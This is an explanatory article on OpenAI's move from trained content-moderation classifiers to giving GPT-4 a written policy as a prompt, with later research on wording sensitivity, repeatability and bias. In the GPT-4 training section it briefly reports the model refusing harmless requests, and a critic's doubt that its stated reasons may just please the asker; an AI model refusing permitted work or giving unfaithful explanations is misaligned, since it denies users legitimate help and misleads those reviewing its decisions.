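# OpenAI's use of written policies as prompts for content moderation, from GPT-4 to gpt-oss-safeguard

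## Content moderation before GPT-4

In August 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed moderating online content by giving its language model GPT-4 a written policy and asking it to label each item under that policy. The proposal, *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), departed from the usual practice of training a separate model on thousands of hand-labelled examples.

Content moderation means deciding which posts, messages and images a service allows, restricts or removes. A content policy is the set of written rules for those decisions. Social media platforms and AI developers both have such policies, and AI developers check both what users ask of a model and what it produces. Traditionally, human moderators did most of this work, with some help from smaller machine-learning models that each covered a particular kind of content.

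### From written policy to trained classifier

A trained classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort content into a fixed set of categories. Policy experts first define the categories and write instructions for labelling. Annotators, often contractors, then label thousands of pieces of text, for example as hateful or not hateful. Engineers train the model on these labelled examples. The model produces a score for each example, and training adjusts the model's parameters to move the score closer to the annotator's label. When the scores are good enough on examples not used in training, the platform picks a threshold and acts on content that scores above it.

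The policy affects the classifier only through the labels on its training examples. The finished classifier takes only a piece of text as input and outputs one score per category. OpenAI says in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that the classifier has to infer the policy from what the examples marked unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

If a forum that forbids all threats decides to permit them in fiction, the experts can rewrite the rule in an afternoon. But the classifier will keep flagging threats in short stories until annotators have relabelled the affected examples and engineers have retrained the model. The annotators will probably also have to find new examples, since the old data may contain little fiction. OpenAI listed this retraining as a drawback of the older method, along with the time and cost of gathering examples, but acknowledged that such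 classifiers can be accurate, fast and cheap to run.

### OpenAI's Moderation endpoint

OpenAI had built a classifier of this kind itself. Markov, Zhang and colleagues announced the Moderation endpoint, a free service for developers who build products on OpenAI's models, in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (August 2022). The service assesses whether text sent by a developer's software is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. The same team explained how they built it in a technical paper, where they were unusually frank about what went wrong.

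*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sets out five top-level categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Harassment was not yet ready when the endpoint launched. Three of the five categories are divided by severity. Under hateful content, the most serious level covers threats and calls for violence against a group, and the next covers derogatory stereotypes. Neutral mentions of group identity are acceptable, as is hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. The classifier returns eight scores, one for each top-level category and one each for sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence. It is a small GPT model whose final layer the team replaced with eight separate output networks.

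Another platform might disagree with these definitions. For example, "I will kill you" counts as violence, though Markov and colleagues acknowledged that it may be unobjectionable in a story. A developer who disagrees can change the score at which their product acts on a text, but has no way to specify an exception for stories.

The training data was hard to gather, mainly because the worst content is rare. In a sample of real user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so annotators reading 10,000 random prompts could expect to find about four of the first and one or two of the second. To get started, the team used public academic datasets and had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, write artificial examples from templates that specified details such as the narrator, the type of text and the level of spelling mistakes.

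The team then applied active learning to traffic on OpenAI's own services, using the current classifier to help choose what people would label next. They drew a large random sample, masked personal information and ran the classifier on the sample. They then selected some items at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Annotators labelled these items, the team retrained the classifier, and the cycle repeated. In a test of the method, about 40% of the items chosen this way had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of items chosen purely at random.

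The labels needed constant checking. When instructions were vague, annotators relied on their own judgement, and the resulting inconsistencies hindered the model's training. Markov and colleagues therefore held regular sessions to review borderline cases, then revised the instructions. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They flagged items where the model disagreed with the human label and audited a sample of them. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged items.

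A classifier that infers rules from examples can learn rules that no policy contains. An early version scored the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Another tended to mark "all immigrants." as hate, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful. The "#" symbol also raised hate scores, which the team attributed to the many short hateful tweets in the academic datasets. The team added 69,000 artificial examples that paired insulting templates with both demographic groups and harmless objects, such as a black blanket, so that neither the insult nor the group name alone would predict the label. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the paper lists higher hate scores for text containing "gay" among the remaining problems.

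### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is a poor measure of a moderation system because most content breaks no rules. If 100 of 1,000 posts violate the policy and a system flags 120 posts, including 90 of the violations, it has wrongly flagged 30 posts and missed 10 violations.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that truly violate: 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of violating posts that the system flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

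F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82,

or about 82%. The harmonic mean sits closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average does, so a system cannot earn a high F1 by flagging nearly everything or nearly nothing. Accuracy offers no such protection. The system in the example gets 960 of 1,000 posts right, but one that flagged nothing at all would still score 90%, and on self-harm at the rate OpenAI found in its traffic it would score 99.96%. Markov and colleagues gave this reason for auditing their annotators by F1, category by category, with the auditors' labels as the standard.

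Precision also depends on how common violations are. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts violated the policy and the system made mistakes at the same rates as before, it would catch 9 violations and wrongly flag 33 other posts, and precision would fall to about 21%. A system with a good F1 score on a test set rich in violations can therefore produce many false alarms on a real platform where violations are rare.

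For the endpoint itself, the team reported a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall across all thresholds; a perfect score is 1. A model trained on about 90,000 public examples and the 69,000 artificial ones scored only 0.086 for self-harm on OpenAI's production data. Adding 60,000 labelled production examples to the training data raised the score to 0.621.

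OpenAI kept its production test data private but released a public test set of web and model-generated text labeled under the 2022 categories. Markov and colleagues used this set to compare their classifier with Perspective API, Jigsaw's service for detecting toxic comments. OpenAI's classifier scored 0.797 on hateful content and Perspective scored 0.691. On Jigsaw's own data, Perspective scored higher in most categories, including insults (0.881 to 0.855). Scores on such tests measure agreement with the policy used for labeling, and Markov and colleagues were not surprised that each system did best on labels that followed its own definitions.

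That matters because OpenAI was still using the public test set in October 2025. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses it to test models that do take a policy as input. By then, one of OpenAI's policies had diverged so far from the 2022 labels that the company had to adapt the policy for the test. The set has also been public since 2022, so later models may have been trained on it.

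The endpoint remains a trained classifier. OpenAI added two categories for advice on committing crimes when it released a new model, described in OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). By OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), there were 13 categories, and the company still described much the same cycle of production data, active learning, expert annotation and artificial examples. The service's documentation, OpenAI's *Moderation*, warns developers that they may also need to recalibrate any custom rules built on the scores as the underlying model changes.

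### Who did the labelling

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a Time magazine investigation, reported that OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Kenya in November 2021. Workers there read them for Sama, a San Francisco contractor with staff in Nairobi. Some passages described child sexual abuse, bestiality, murder, suicide and torture in graphic detail. OpenAI confirmed that the work contributed to a toxic-content detector that it later built into ChatGPT, but the article does not connect it to the Moderation endpoint by name.

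Around three dozen workers formed three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. According to payslips and internal documents that Perrigo reviewed, they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, while OpenAI's contracts had it paying Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax and that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, a profile of Nairobi team leader Richard Mathenge, gives a lower figure of under $1 an hour. Bonuses may account for the gap, since the junior labellers' basic salary of $170 a month is roughly 87 cents an hour over a five-day week of nine-hour shifts.

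Three employees told Perrigo that they had to read and label 150 to 250 passages per shift, some more than 1,000 words long, whereas Sama said the number was 70. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them, and one had recurring visions of a scene involving an animal and a child. They called the counselling sessions rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups, and OpenAI said it had understood that workers could decline any task without penalty. Markov and colleagues had written that OpenAI's annotators in general were vetted by counsellors beforehand, had access to mental health resources and had the right to leave at any point. Four anonymous interviews cannot establish how the whole group fared, but they show that the stated protections did not reach everyone.

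Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. Sama said it did so because OpenAI's instructions for a separate image-collection project included illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Most of the labellers moved to other work without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and some lost their jobs.

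The documents show that in March 2022 a labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether an erotic story counted as sexual violence. The story begins with a rape, and the victim later reciprocates. Perrigo found no record of a reply. Whichever label she chose would have gone into the training data as a yes or no, with no indication that the rules didn't clearly cover the story.

### GPT-4 as a reader of rubrics

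The alternative required a language model that could apply written rules reliably. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Semafor in an interview for *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* that GPT-3 had not been strong enough and that the ability emerged in GPT-4 roughly a year before the August 2023 announcement. Semafor also suggested that the Time investigation may have influenced OpenAI's decision to take most people out of the process. The investigation may have added urgency, but by Weng's account GPT-4 had the ability some months before the article appeared.

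OpenAI first used written policies as prompts in training GPT-4 itself. It fine-tuned the model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which contractors judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and its predictions serve as a reward signal for further training. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) that this left the model sometimes giving harmful advice and sometimes refusing harmless requests, partly because the instructions to contractors had been underspecified.

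In training GPT-4, OpenAI used classifiers it called rule-based reward models. Each was a copy of GPT-4 that had not been trained on labelled examples for the task. It received the answer under review, optionally the user's request, and a rubric written by a person, usually a list of multiple-choice options. A simple rubric might sort answers into refusals in the desired style, evasive or rambling refusals, disallowed content and safe replies. The training procedure rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests known to be harmful and answering those known to be safe. OpenAI also had its models rewrite harmful requests into near-identical harmless ones, and used the same classifiers to check that GPT-4 did not refuse them.

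One rubric in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* has options from A to R and separates, for example, a bare apology from a refusal that gives reasons. The model must give the letter first and then a step-by-step explanation. Because a language model writes its output in order, the explanation cannot have affected the choice of letter.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That figure reflects all the safety measures together, including new training data, so it does not show how much the rubrics contributed. The rubrics also had a narrower purpose than moderation. Classifiers used them to grade one model's answers during training, and much of each rubric concerned the style of a refusal.

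A less prominent passage of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a method closer to the August proposal. OpenAI had been giving GPT-4 a draft content policy, having it classify test examples, and using its mistakes to find gaps in the policy. It had also used GPT-4 to produce first-pass labels, which people then reviewed, for training ordinary classifiers. The published example is a policy on sexual content with three labels: N0 for non-sexual content, N1 for erotic content and N2 for content depicting acts that would generally be illegal. It also gives definitions and a few worked cases. The prompt ends by asking whether a line about a brother and sister is N0 or N1. GPT-4 answered N2, as the policy required, although the question had not offered that label. When asked to explain, it cited the policy's clause on incest. OpenAI described GPT-4's performance at such labelling as high but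 gave no figure, and promised a fuller publication.

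## August 2023: OpenAI gives GPT-4 the written policy

Lilian Weng, Vik Goel and Andrea Vallone of OpenAI published the fuller account in a short post on 15 August 2023. In their method, GPT-4 receives the content policy and an item of content in a single prompt and returns a label. When a platform edits the policy, the new rule applies from the next item onwards. The name for this arrangement, policy-as-prompt, dates from 2025.

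A policy written for human moderators may make a poor prompt, because experienced staff can fill its gaps from memory and habit. Much of the method is finding those gaps.

### How the loop works

Policy experts write the policy, then label a small number of examples according to it to create what OpenAI calls a golden set. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its choice, look for ambiguous definitions and rewrite the policy. GPT-4 then labels the examples again using the new policy, and the experts repeat the process until they are satisfied.

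Only the policy changes in this process. The model stays the same, although VentureBeat described the process as a framework for training GPT-4. Markov and colleagues had earlier revised their instructions in a similar way, after reviewing borderline cases with human annotators. GPT-4 can relabel a whole set of examples much faster than a team of annotators could, so the experts can try many more wordings.

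OpenAI gave no numerical standard for when to stop revising the policy and no recommended size for the golden set. Both matter because the experts adjust the policy to fit the same examples they use to check it. They could reach full agreement on 50 examples by adding a clause for each hard case, and the policy could still fail on new ones. Testing on fresh examples would be fairer, but even if GPT-4 matched the experts on all 50 items in a new random sample, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 6%. With no errors observed, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. On a platform with a million posts a day, that would allow for up to 60,000 disputed labels a day. Since violations are rare, a random sample of 50 also might not contain any.

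### The disagreement over label K3

OpenAI illustrated the loop with a policy on illicit behaviour. According to Search Engine Journal's *Can GPT-4 Reduce The Human Cost Of Content Moderation?*, an expert labelled an item K3, for promoting non-violent harm, but GPT-4 found no violation. From GPT-4's explanation, the expert saw that the policy did not clearly place property theft under K3.

A request for advice on stealing a car shows how this can happen. The law firm Foley & Lardner used such advice as an example of what a policy might prohibit. If the policy defines K3 only as promoting non-violent harm, one reader may count the owner's loss as harm, while another may take "harm" to mean injury or distress, which a car theft need not cause. The expert knows which meaning the platform intends, but GPT-4 has only the policy's wording. Adding something like "including theft of or damage to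 property" makes it clear that the request belongs in K3, and GPT-4 should return that label on the next pass.

The experts then need to rerun the whole golden set, since the new wording can change other labels. The added clause might also cover a burglary in a crime novel, or a question about how car thieves work from someone who wants to stop them. The policy may then need an exception for fiction or crime prevention.

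Sometimes the policy is clear and either GPT-4 or the expert has made a mistake. If the policy had already listed theft under K3, the error would be GPT-4's, and extra wording would only lengthen the policy to work around one model's weakness. If the expert misapplied the policy, the golden set needs correcting, not the policy. Search Engine Journal leaves some doubt about the K3 case, because it describes the policy as unclear but also says GPT-4 missed a nuance. A second expert who had seen neither label could apply the policy to the same item, and if the two experts disagreed, the policy would probably be unclear. OpenAI's published steps include no such check. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* summarised the aim as adjusting the policy until the model reaches the expert's rating, which makes the expert's rating correct by default.

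Later work supports the idea that the policy's wording matters. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that more detailed instructions brought models closer to human judgements of posts on the social network Bluesky. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) uses the same labelling model to compare policies, including some that an AI research agent drafted.

### Distillation into a smaller model

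Running GPT-4 on everything is expensive, partly because the model has to process the policy again for every item. With a 2,000-word policy and a 20-word comment, the policy makes up 99% of the text. OpenAI therefore suggested that platforms with a lot of content could add an optional last step and use GPT-4's labels to fine-tune a much smaller model. Training a small model on a larger one's output is called distillation.

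The result is again a trained classifier, with GPT-4 labelling the data instead of human annotators. GPT-4 can apply a new rule at once, but the small model keeps applying the old one until it is retrained on relabelled data. GPT-4 relabels the data much faster than people would, but engineers still have to train and test the small model. The small model also learns any mistakes in GPT-4's labels.

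How quickly a platform can change its rules therefore depends on which version it runs. OpenAI gave no separate figure for updating a distilled model. Its own Moderation endpoint shows that a policy can be written long before a classifier covers it. OpenAI already had a policy on illicit behaviour in August 2023, but the endpoint had no category for it until a new model was released in 2024. There may have been other reasons for the delay.

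### The three claimed benefits

OpenAI claimed that the method would make labels more consistent, speed up policy changes and reduce the strain on moderators. It gave arguments for all three but reported no measurements of any of them.

OpenAI argued that GPT-4 would make labels more consistent because people interpret long policies differently and take time to absorb changes, whereas a language model is sensitive to fine differences in wording and adapts to an update instantly. OpenAI could have tested this by running GPT-4 several times on the same items and comparing its agreement with itself to the agreement among moderators, but it published no such test. Sensitivity to wording also has a drawback, since an edit meant only to tidy a sentence could change verdicts. Consistent labels can still be wrong, because a single model may misread a clause the same way across the whole platform,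 whereas a hundred moderators would probably misread it in different ways.

OpenAI said the policy cycle would shrink from months to hours. The Star's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is testing content moderation systems* (2023) reported the claim as six months of work done in about a day. OpenAI did not give an example of a particular policy and how long it took. The claim is still plausible for the time spent recruiting labellers, briefing them and waiting for their work. Weng told Semafor that the method does not require a large group of human moderators. But experts still have to decide what the rule should be, such as whether a platform should allow graphic accounts of a war.

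OpenAI based the third benefit on the emotional exhaustion that harmful content can cause, but did not estimate how much exposure the method removes. The experience of the Kenyan labellers partly supports this claim, and VentureBeat noted the irony that OpenAI had itself relied on such work. Semafor expected the method to drastically reduce the number of people doing this work. Yet experts must still read the golden set, and the cases left for people may be among the worst. The Decoder pointed out that moderators might lose their jobs rather than move on to complex cases as OpenAI hoped. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* added that developers also need people to label harmful text to build toxicity filters for language models.

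### GPT-4 against human moderators

The post included one result, a bar chart comparing GPT-4 with experienced, well-trained moderators (Pool A) and moderators with light training (Pool B). According to the caption, which McKay reproduced in *OpenAI Proposes Using GPT-4 for Content Moderation*, GPT-4's labelling quality was about the same as Pool B's, and Pool A's was higher than both. The categories included sexual content involving minors, threatening hate, self-harm and graphic violence, according to Just Security. The Moderation endpoint also has these four categories. The Decoder reprinted the chart and wrote that the well-trained moderators did best in every area, though often by a small margin.

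Semafor, VentureBeat and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI finds GPT-4 can improve online platforms' content moderation efforts* (2023) all reported that GPT-4 outperformed the lightly trained group, but the caption says only that their quality was similar.

Neither these reports nor the text of the post quotes a score from the chart. The text also omits the number of items, the size of each pool, the meaning of "light training" and the source of the correct labels. If the policy experts set those labels and had also trained Pool A, some of Pool A's lead could come from shared habits that aren't in the written policy. It is also unclear whether the experts had refined the policy on the test items, which would have favoured GPT-4. Without separate figures for precision and recall, readers can't tell whether GPT-4's mistakes were mostly missed violations or false alarms. The chart is reasonable evidence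 that GPT-4 was within the range of human performance on some serious categories, but it can't be used to predict error rates on a real platform.

### The contrast with Constitutional AI

OpenAI distinguished its method from Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic. It wrote that Constitutional AI relies mainly on the model's "own internalized judgment of what is safe", and that OpenAI's approach made revising a platform's policy much faster and easier.

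*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) also starts from written rules, with 16 principles about harm for each of two training stages. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a feedback model receives a conversation, two possible replies and one principle, and picks the less harmful reply. The researchers use about 183,000 of these comparisons, together with human judgements of helpfulness, to train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The trained assistant doesn't need the principles in its prompt, because training has built their influence into its parameters.

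The feedback model's job is similar to GPT-4's in OpenAI's method, since both apply a written rule to a piece of text. But Anthropic used the verdicts to train an assistant, so changing the principles means generating new comparisons and training again. OpenAI's method only requires editing the prompt, which is an advantage for a platform that often revises its rules. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also aimed to shorten iteration time, by removing the need to collect new human labels whenever they altered the objective.

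OpenAI's remark about internalised judgement is fair to some of the principles. One asks for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", which leaves the model to work out nearly everything about such a person. A detailed content policy leaves less to work out, but the model still has to interpret some of it, as GPT-4's reading of K3 showed.

The contrast weakens further if a platform takes OpenAI's optional last step, because a distilled model also learns its rules through training. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 using rewards from a copy of the model that applied written rubrics, which is much like Anthropic's second stage. It also planned to borrow from Constitutional AI by having models use high-level descriptions of harm to look for risks that existing policies did not cover.

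### Admitted limits and early reactions

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's judgements could reflect biases from its training, and that people would need to monitor, validate and refine the results. It wanted human reviewers to focus on the edge cases most useful for improving a policy. To improve the labels, it was also exploring chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and self-critique.

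In *OpenAI proposes a new way to use GPT-4 for content moderation*, TechCrunch doubted that OpenAI had solved the problem of bias. It noted that older versions of Perspective often missed hate speech containing reclaimed slurs or altered spellings, and that annotators who identified as African American or LGBTQ+ often labelled content differently from those who did not. GPT-4 does not need a new group of annotators for each rule, but people's judgements helped shape the model. The golden set also gives a few experts more influence than any single annotator had before.

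Dave Willner, who had run trust and safety at OpenAI until shortly before the announcement, told the newsletter Platformer that GPT-4 was probably less accurate than he was, but competitive with the median working moderator in at least some categories. He expected it to improve soon. Techdirt quoted his remarks in *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation*. Willner was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI's post thanks him in its acknowledgements.

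Alex Stamos, then director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, had seen students test GPT-4 and described the results on a Stanford Law School podcast, *MC “Weekly” Update 9/6*. More than 30 student teams in a ten-week course each built a moderation bot for the chat service Discord. They could use GPT-4, Perspective, other moderation services or a classifier they had trained themselves, and they counted how often each tool was right and wrong on test data. Several teams found that GPT-4 did best. Stamos had expected the custom classifiers to do best, and was also surprised at how little work GPT-4 required.

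These tests were independent of OpenAI, except that it donated access to the model. Most teams gave GPT-4 a handful of examples labelled good or bad, so the results are little evidence of how well it applies a long written policy, which is what OpenAI proposed. Stamos limited his praise to English text and thought GPT-4 was too expensive for any platform at the time. He suspected that a company the size of Google or Facebook could still build a better dedicated classifier, and he said people were still absolutely necessary.

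Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, thought GPT-4 would be a helpful tool but found OpenAI naively optimistic. He mainly questioned whether its decisions were repeatable. A language model generates words by probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and users already complain that moderators treat similar posts differently. He also saw little sign that a model could recognise people who disguise abuse as ordinary speech and then protest when a moderator removes it.

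Masnick also doubted GPT-4's explanations. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for most moderation decisions. GPT-4 will give a reason when asked, but Masnick saw no way of knowing whether it was accurate or just what the person asking wanted to hear. This is less of a problem inside OpenAI's loop, where an expert can compare the stated reason with the policy and, unlike a user whose post was removed, can rewrite the clause and see whether the label changes.

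## 2024 to 2026: Outside tests of wording, bias and accountability

From 2024 to 2026, researchers outside OpenAI examined how much a policy's wording affects a model's classifications. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) found that labelling content with general-purpose models could be "quite brittle", because the models lose track of long instructions and lack people's intuitive sense of social norms. Willner had left OpenAI by then, and Chakrabarti had led the civic integrity team at Facebook. Their rules for drafting policies draw on both experience and experiments, but they published no scores, so the rules are more practitioners' advice than measured results.

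### Drafting rules for policy prompts

If a hate speech policy does not list the groups it protects, a model may overlook gender, or extend protection to people who share a hobby. Willner and Chakrabarti therefore advised policy writers to define each important term once and reuse it in the same form. They also recommended headings, lists and bold type in Markdown, a formatting syntax that is common on the web and so in models' training data.

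The order of categories matters too, because content tends to end up in the first category it fits, even if a later one fits better. Common categories, usually the permitted ones, should generally come first, although a category whose content the platform must not miss may need to come earlier. A narrow category such as child sexual abuse material should precede a broader one that contains it, such as sexual content. Narrow categories also make it easier to find the clause that caused a mistake. Each category should list its exclusions before its inclusions, since most content falls outside any given category.

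Suppose a forum has the rule "No hateful posts about groups." A version along these lines might read:

- **Protected class:** people who share a race, religion, disability, sex or sexual orientation.
- **H0, no hate (check this first):** the text mentions no **protected class**, or mentions one only in neutral or favourable terms.
- **H1, hateful threat:** *Does not include* text that quotes a threat in order to report or condemn it. *Includes* text that threatens or plans violence against a **protected class**, or against a person for belonging to one.

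Under the original rule, a model could flag a rant about cyclists because cyclists are a group. Under the new rule, the rant gets H0, and the forum needs a separate rule if it wants to forbid threats against cyclists. A post that quotes a threat against a mosque to condemn the threat should no longer get an H1 label. A full policy would need more categories, such as slurs and dehumanising language.

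Willner and Chakrabarti admitted that such documents are onerous to write and can be repetitive enough to put off human readers.

### The Spotify experiment

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) named the method and measured the effect of wording. The researchers, all at Spotify, worked with moderators from a large music platform to label 2,115 playlist requests written by users. The paper reports on six of the dataset's sixteen categories: not violating, harm, self-harm, hate, sexual content and jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's restrictions). The prompt gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, the name and definition of each category, and the researchers restricted its answers to those names.

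They then rewrote the policy text in five ways. One version had altered punctuation, with stray and missing commas. Another was structured with bullet points and sections, a third was concise, a fourth was verbose, and the last used simple language meant for human annotators. The researchers ran each version five times and averaged the accuracy. The structured version scored highest and the verbose one lowest. Accuracy also changed when they put the policy into data formats such as XML or JSON.

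The punctuated and concise versions had almost the same average accuracy, at 0.7890 and 0.7897, a difference well within chance (p = 0.631). If those averages cover all 2,115 requests, the gap is about one and a half requests. The two prompts still gave different verdicts on some requests. This is predictive multiplicity, in which models or prompts of about equal overall accuracy disagree about individual items. Because each prompt was wrong about 21% of the time, overall accuracy alone would allow any rate of disagreement from zero, if they made exactly the same mistakes, to about 42%, if they had no mistakes in common. Palla and colleagues broke accuracy down by category but did not report how many verdicts changed, so it is unclear how often the prompts disagreed.

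Some of the changes may have been reasonable, because the versions did not mean exactly the same thing. The original hate policy covers "praising, supporting, or calling for violence", while the concise version mentions endorsing or advocating it. The verbose version covers requests with the potential to incite violence, which is arguably broader. Human moderators might also decide a few cases differently depending on which version they used.

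In another test with models from several providers, the larger models were less sensitive to wording, but it still affected them. Structured text was not always best. In one comparison, models were about five points more accurate on hate with the annotators' version than with the structured one, although the two versions' overall averages barely differed.

### Why extra words hurt and extra rules helped

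Palla and colleagues also added content to the policy in stages. The shortest hate policy was a single sentence about inciting violence or hatred against people because of characteristics such as race or religion. The fullest version added calls for exclusion, dehumanising statements, slurs and the glorification of hate groups. Average accuracy rose as the policy grew, though some categories improved more than others.

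The most likely explanation for the verbose version's poor results is that its extra words gave the model no more information for deciding cases, although the researchers did not test this directly. It opened, for example, by explaining that the policy was "dedicated to addressing and regulating" certain prompts. Earlier studies cited in the paper had found that longer inputs alone can reduce performance. A clause about glorifying hate groups, by contrast, adds useful information because it covers cases that the one-sentence policy left open, such as a request for a playlist celebrating one of those groups.

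*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested newer models on Bluesky posts and found the same effect. Detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the number of random posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. But 95% to 96% of verdicts stayed the same at every level of detail. Both findings can be true because violations are rare. If a model flags 8 posts in 100 under a short policy and 4 under a long one, it may have changed only four verdicts. The F1 scores are imprecise because the researchers judged only 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe.

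### Repeatability

In *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (2026), Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer concluded that results do not depend on the exact prompt. They had GPT rate 300 State of the Union excerpts from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, such as populism and religious rhetoric, under 100 versions of the instructions. One version had 32 words, and another had 563 words of mock-archaic English. The average correlation with ratings from the standard prompt ranged from 0.76 to 0.98 across the ten qualities. OpenAI supported the research, and two of the three authors worked there.

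The model did respond to changes in meaning, as a policy's author would want. Tweets praising wildlife scored an average of 85 for being "pro environment" when the researchers left the term undefined, but 6 when they defined it only as support for clean energy.

High correlations are less reassuring for moderation, because a platform has to turn each rating into a verdict. If the ratings from one prompt are ten points higher than those from another on every post, the two sets correlate perfectly. But with a cut-off of 50, the verdicts are opposite for every post with a lower rating between 40 and 50. The task was also easier than moderation in some ways. Presidential speeches are in polished English, nobody wrote them to get past a filter, and populism is a more familiar idea than a platform's own definition of harassment.

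*Navigating the Prompt Space* (Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on sorting text into fixed categories, as moderation does. The models sorted the titles of US congressional bills into 21 policy topics, and survey answers into emotional or neutral. The study tried adding label descriptions, notes on the task and worked examples to the prompts. The first addition brought most of the improvement, and further ones sometimes lowered accuracy. One note concerned abortion bills, which the official codebook places under civil rights but the models often labelled as health. A moderation model may likewise follow the ordinary meaning of a category unless the prompt spells out a platform's unusual rule.

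The same researchers sent identical prompts repeatedly with the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, set to zero. At that setting the model should always pick the most probable word. Labels in the survey task still varied between requests, by an amount that depended on the model and the prompt. This supports some of Masnick's doubts about repeatability, at least for models of that generation. Neither task involved people trying to disguise abuse, so the results cannot be used as an error rate for moderation.

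### Predictive multiplicity in trained classifiers

Trained classifiers can also give arbitrary verdicts. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determined some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed close enough to a reference model. Across four test sets, 34% of texts received conflicting verdicts from at least two versions. For a second classifier, with 16 versions, the figure was 24%.

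This measure treats a text the same way whether one version dissents or half of them do. The researchers therefore also calculated how often two randomly chosen versions disagree. If *k* out of *M* versions flag a text, the chance of disagreement is

2*k*(*M* − *k*) / (*M*(*M* − 1)).

If one of the 35 versions gives a different verdict from the rest on a text, 5.7% of the pairs of versions disagree, and a split of 17 to 18 gives 51.4%. The average over all texts was 8.3%, so swapping one version for another would change about one verdict in twelve while hardly affecting accuracy. Incidental wording in a policy prompt can have a similar effect to the seed, but policy experts can at least argue about which of two wordings is clearer, and they have no such reason to prefer one seed to another.

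### Bias by group, dialect and language

Arbitrary verdicts were more common on some subjects than others. In the first of the two classifiers, Gomez and colleagues found conflicts on about 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts, compared with about 30% of misogynist or misandrist ones.

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, between March and August 2024. None of the five takes a written policy as input. In a set of short posts where the hate speech was explicit, OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged 41% of the harmless posts and missed 9% of the hateful ones. In a set where the hate was more implicit, such as stereotypes, it wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless posts and missed 53% of the hateful ones. The services also tended to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged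 hate speech. In one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half were harmless.

The groups with the worst results varied by dataset, so one dataset is not enough to establish which groups a system treats worst. When separating hateful from harmless texts about LGBTQIA+ people, the endpoint scored 72% on long comments, its lowest result for any group, but 95% on the short posts, its highest. OpenAI released a new model for the endpoint the month after these tests ended, so the figures describe an older version.

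A written policy could correct some of these errors. Willner and Chakrabarti's definition of slurs, for example, excludes reclaimed ones. A model may still struggle to apply this exception without knowing who is speaking, since the same word can be an insult from a stranger or a joke between friends. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that GPT-4 might be biased, but there are few measured results for models given a policy, apart from the company's later scores for gpt-oss-safeguard. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the Bluesky researchers left bias to future work, noting that it could come from the model, the policy or the example decisions.

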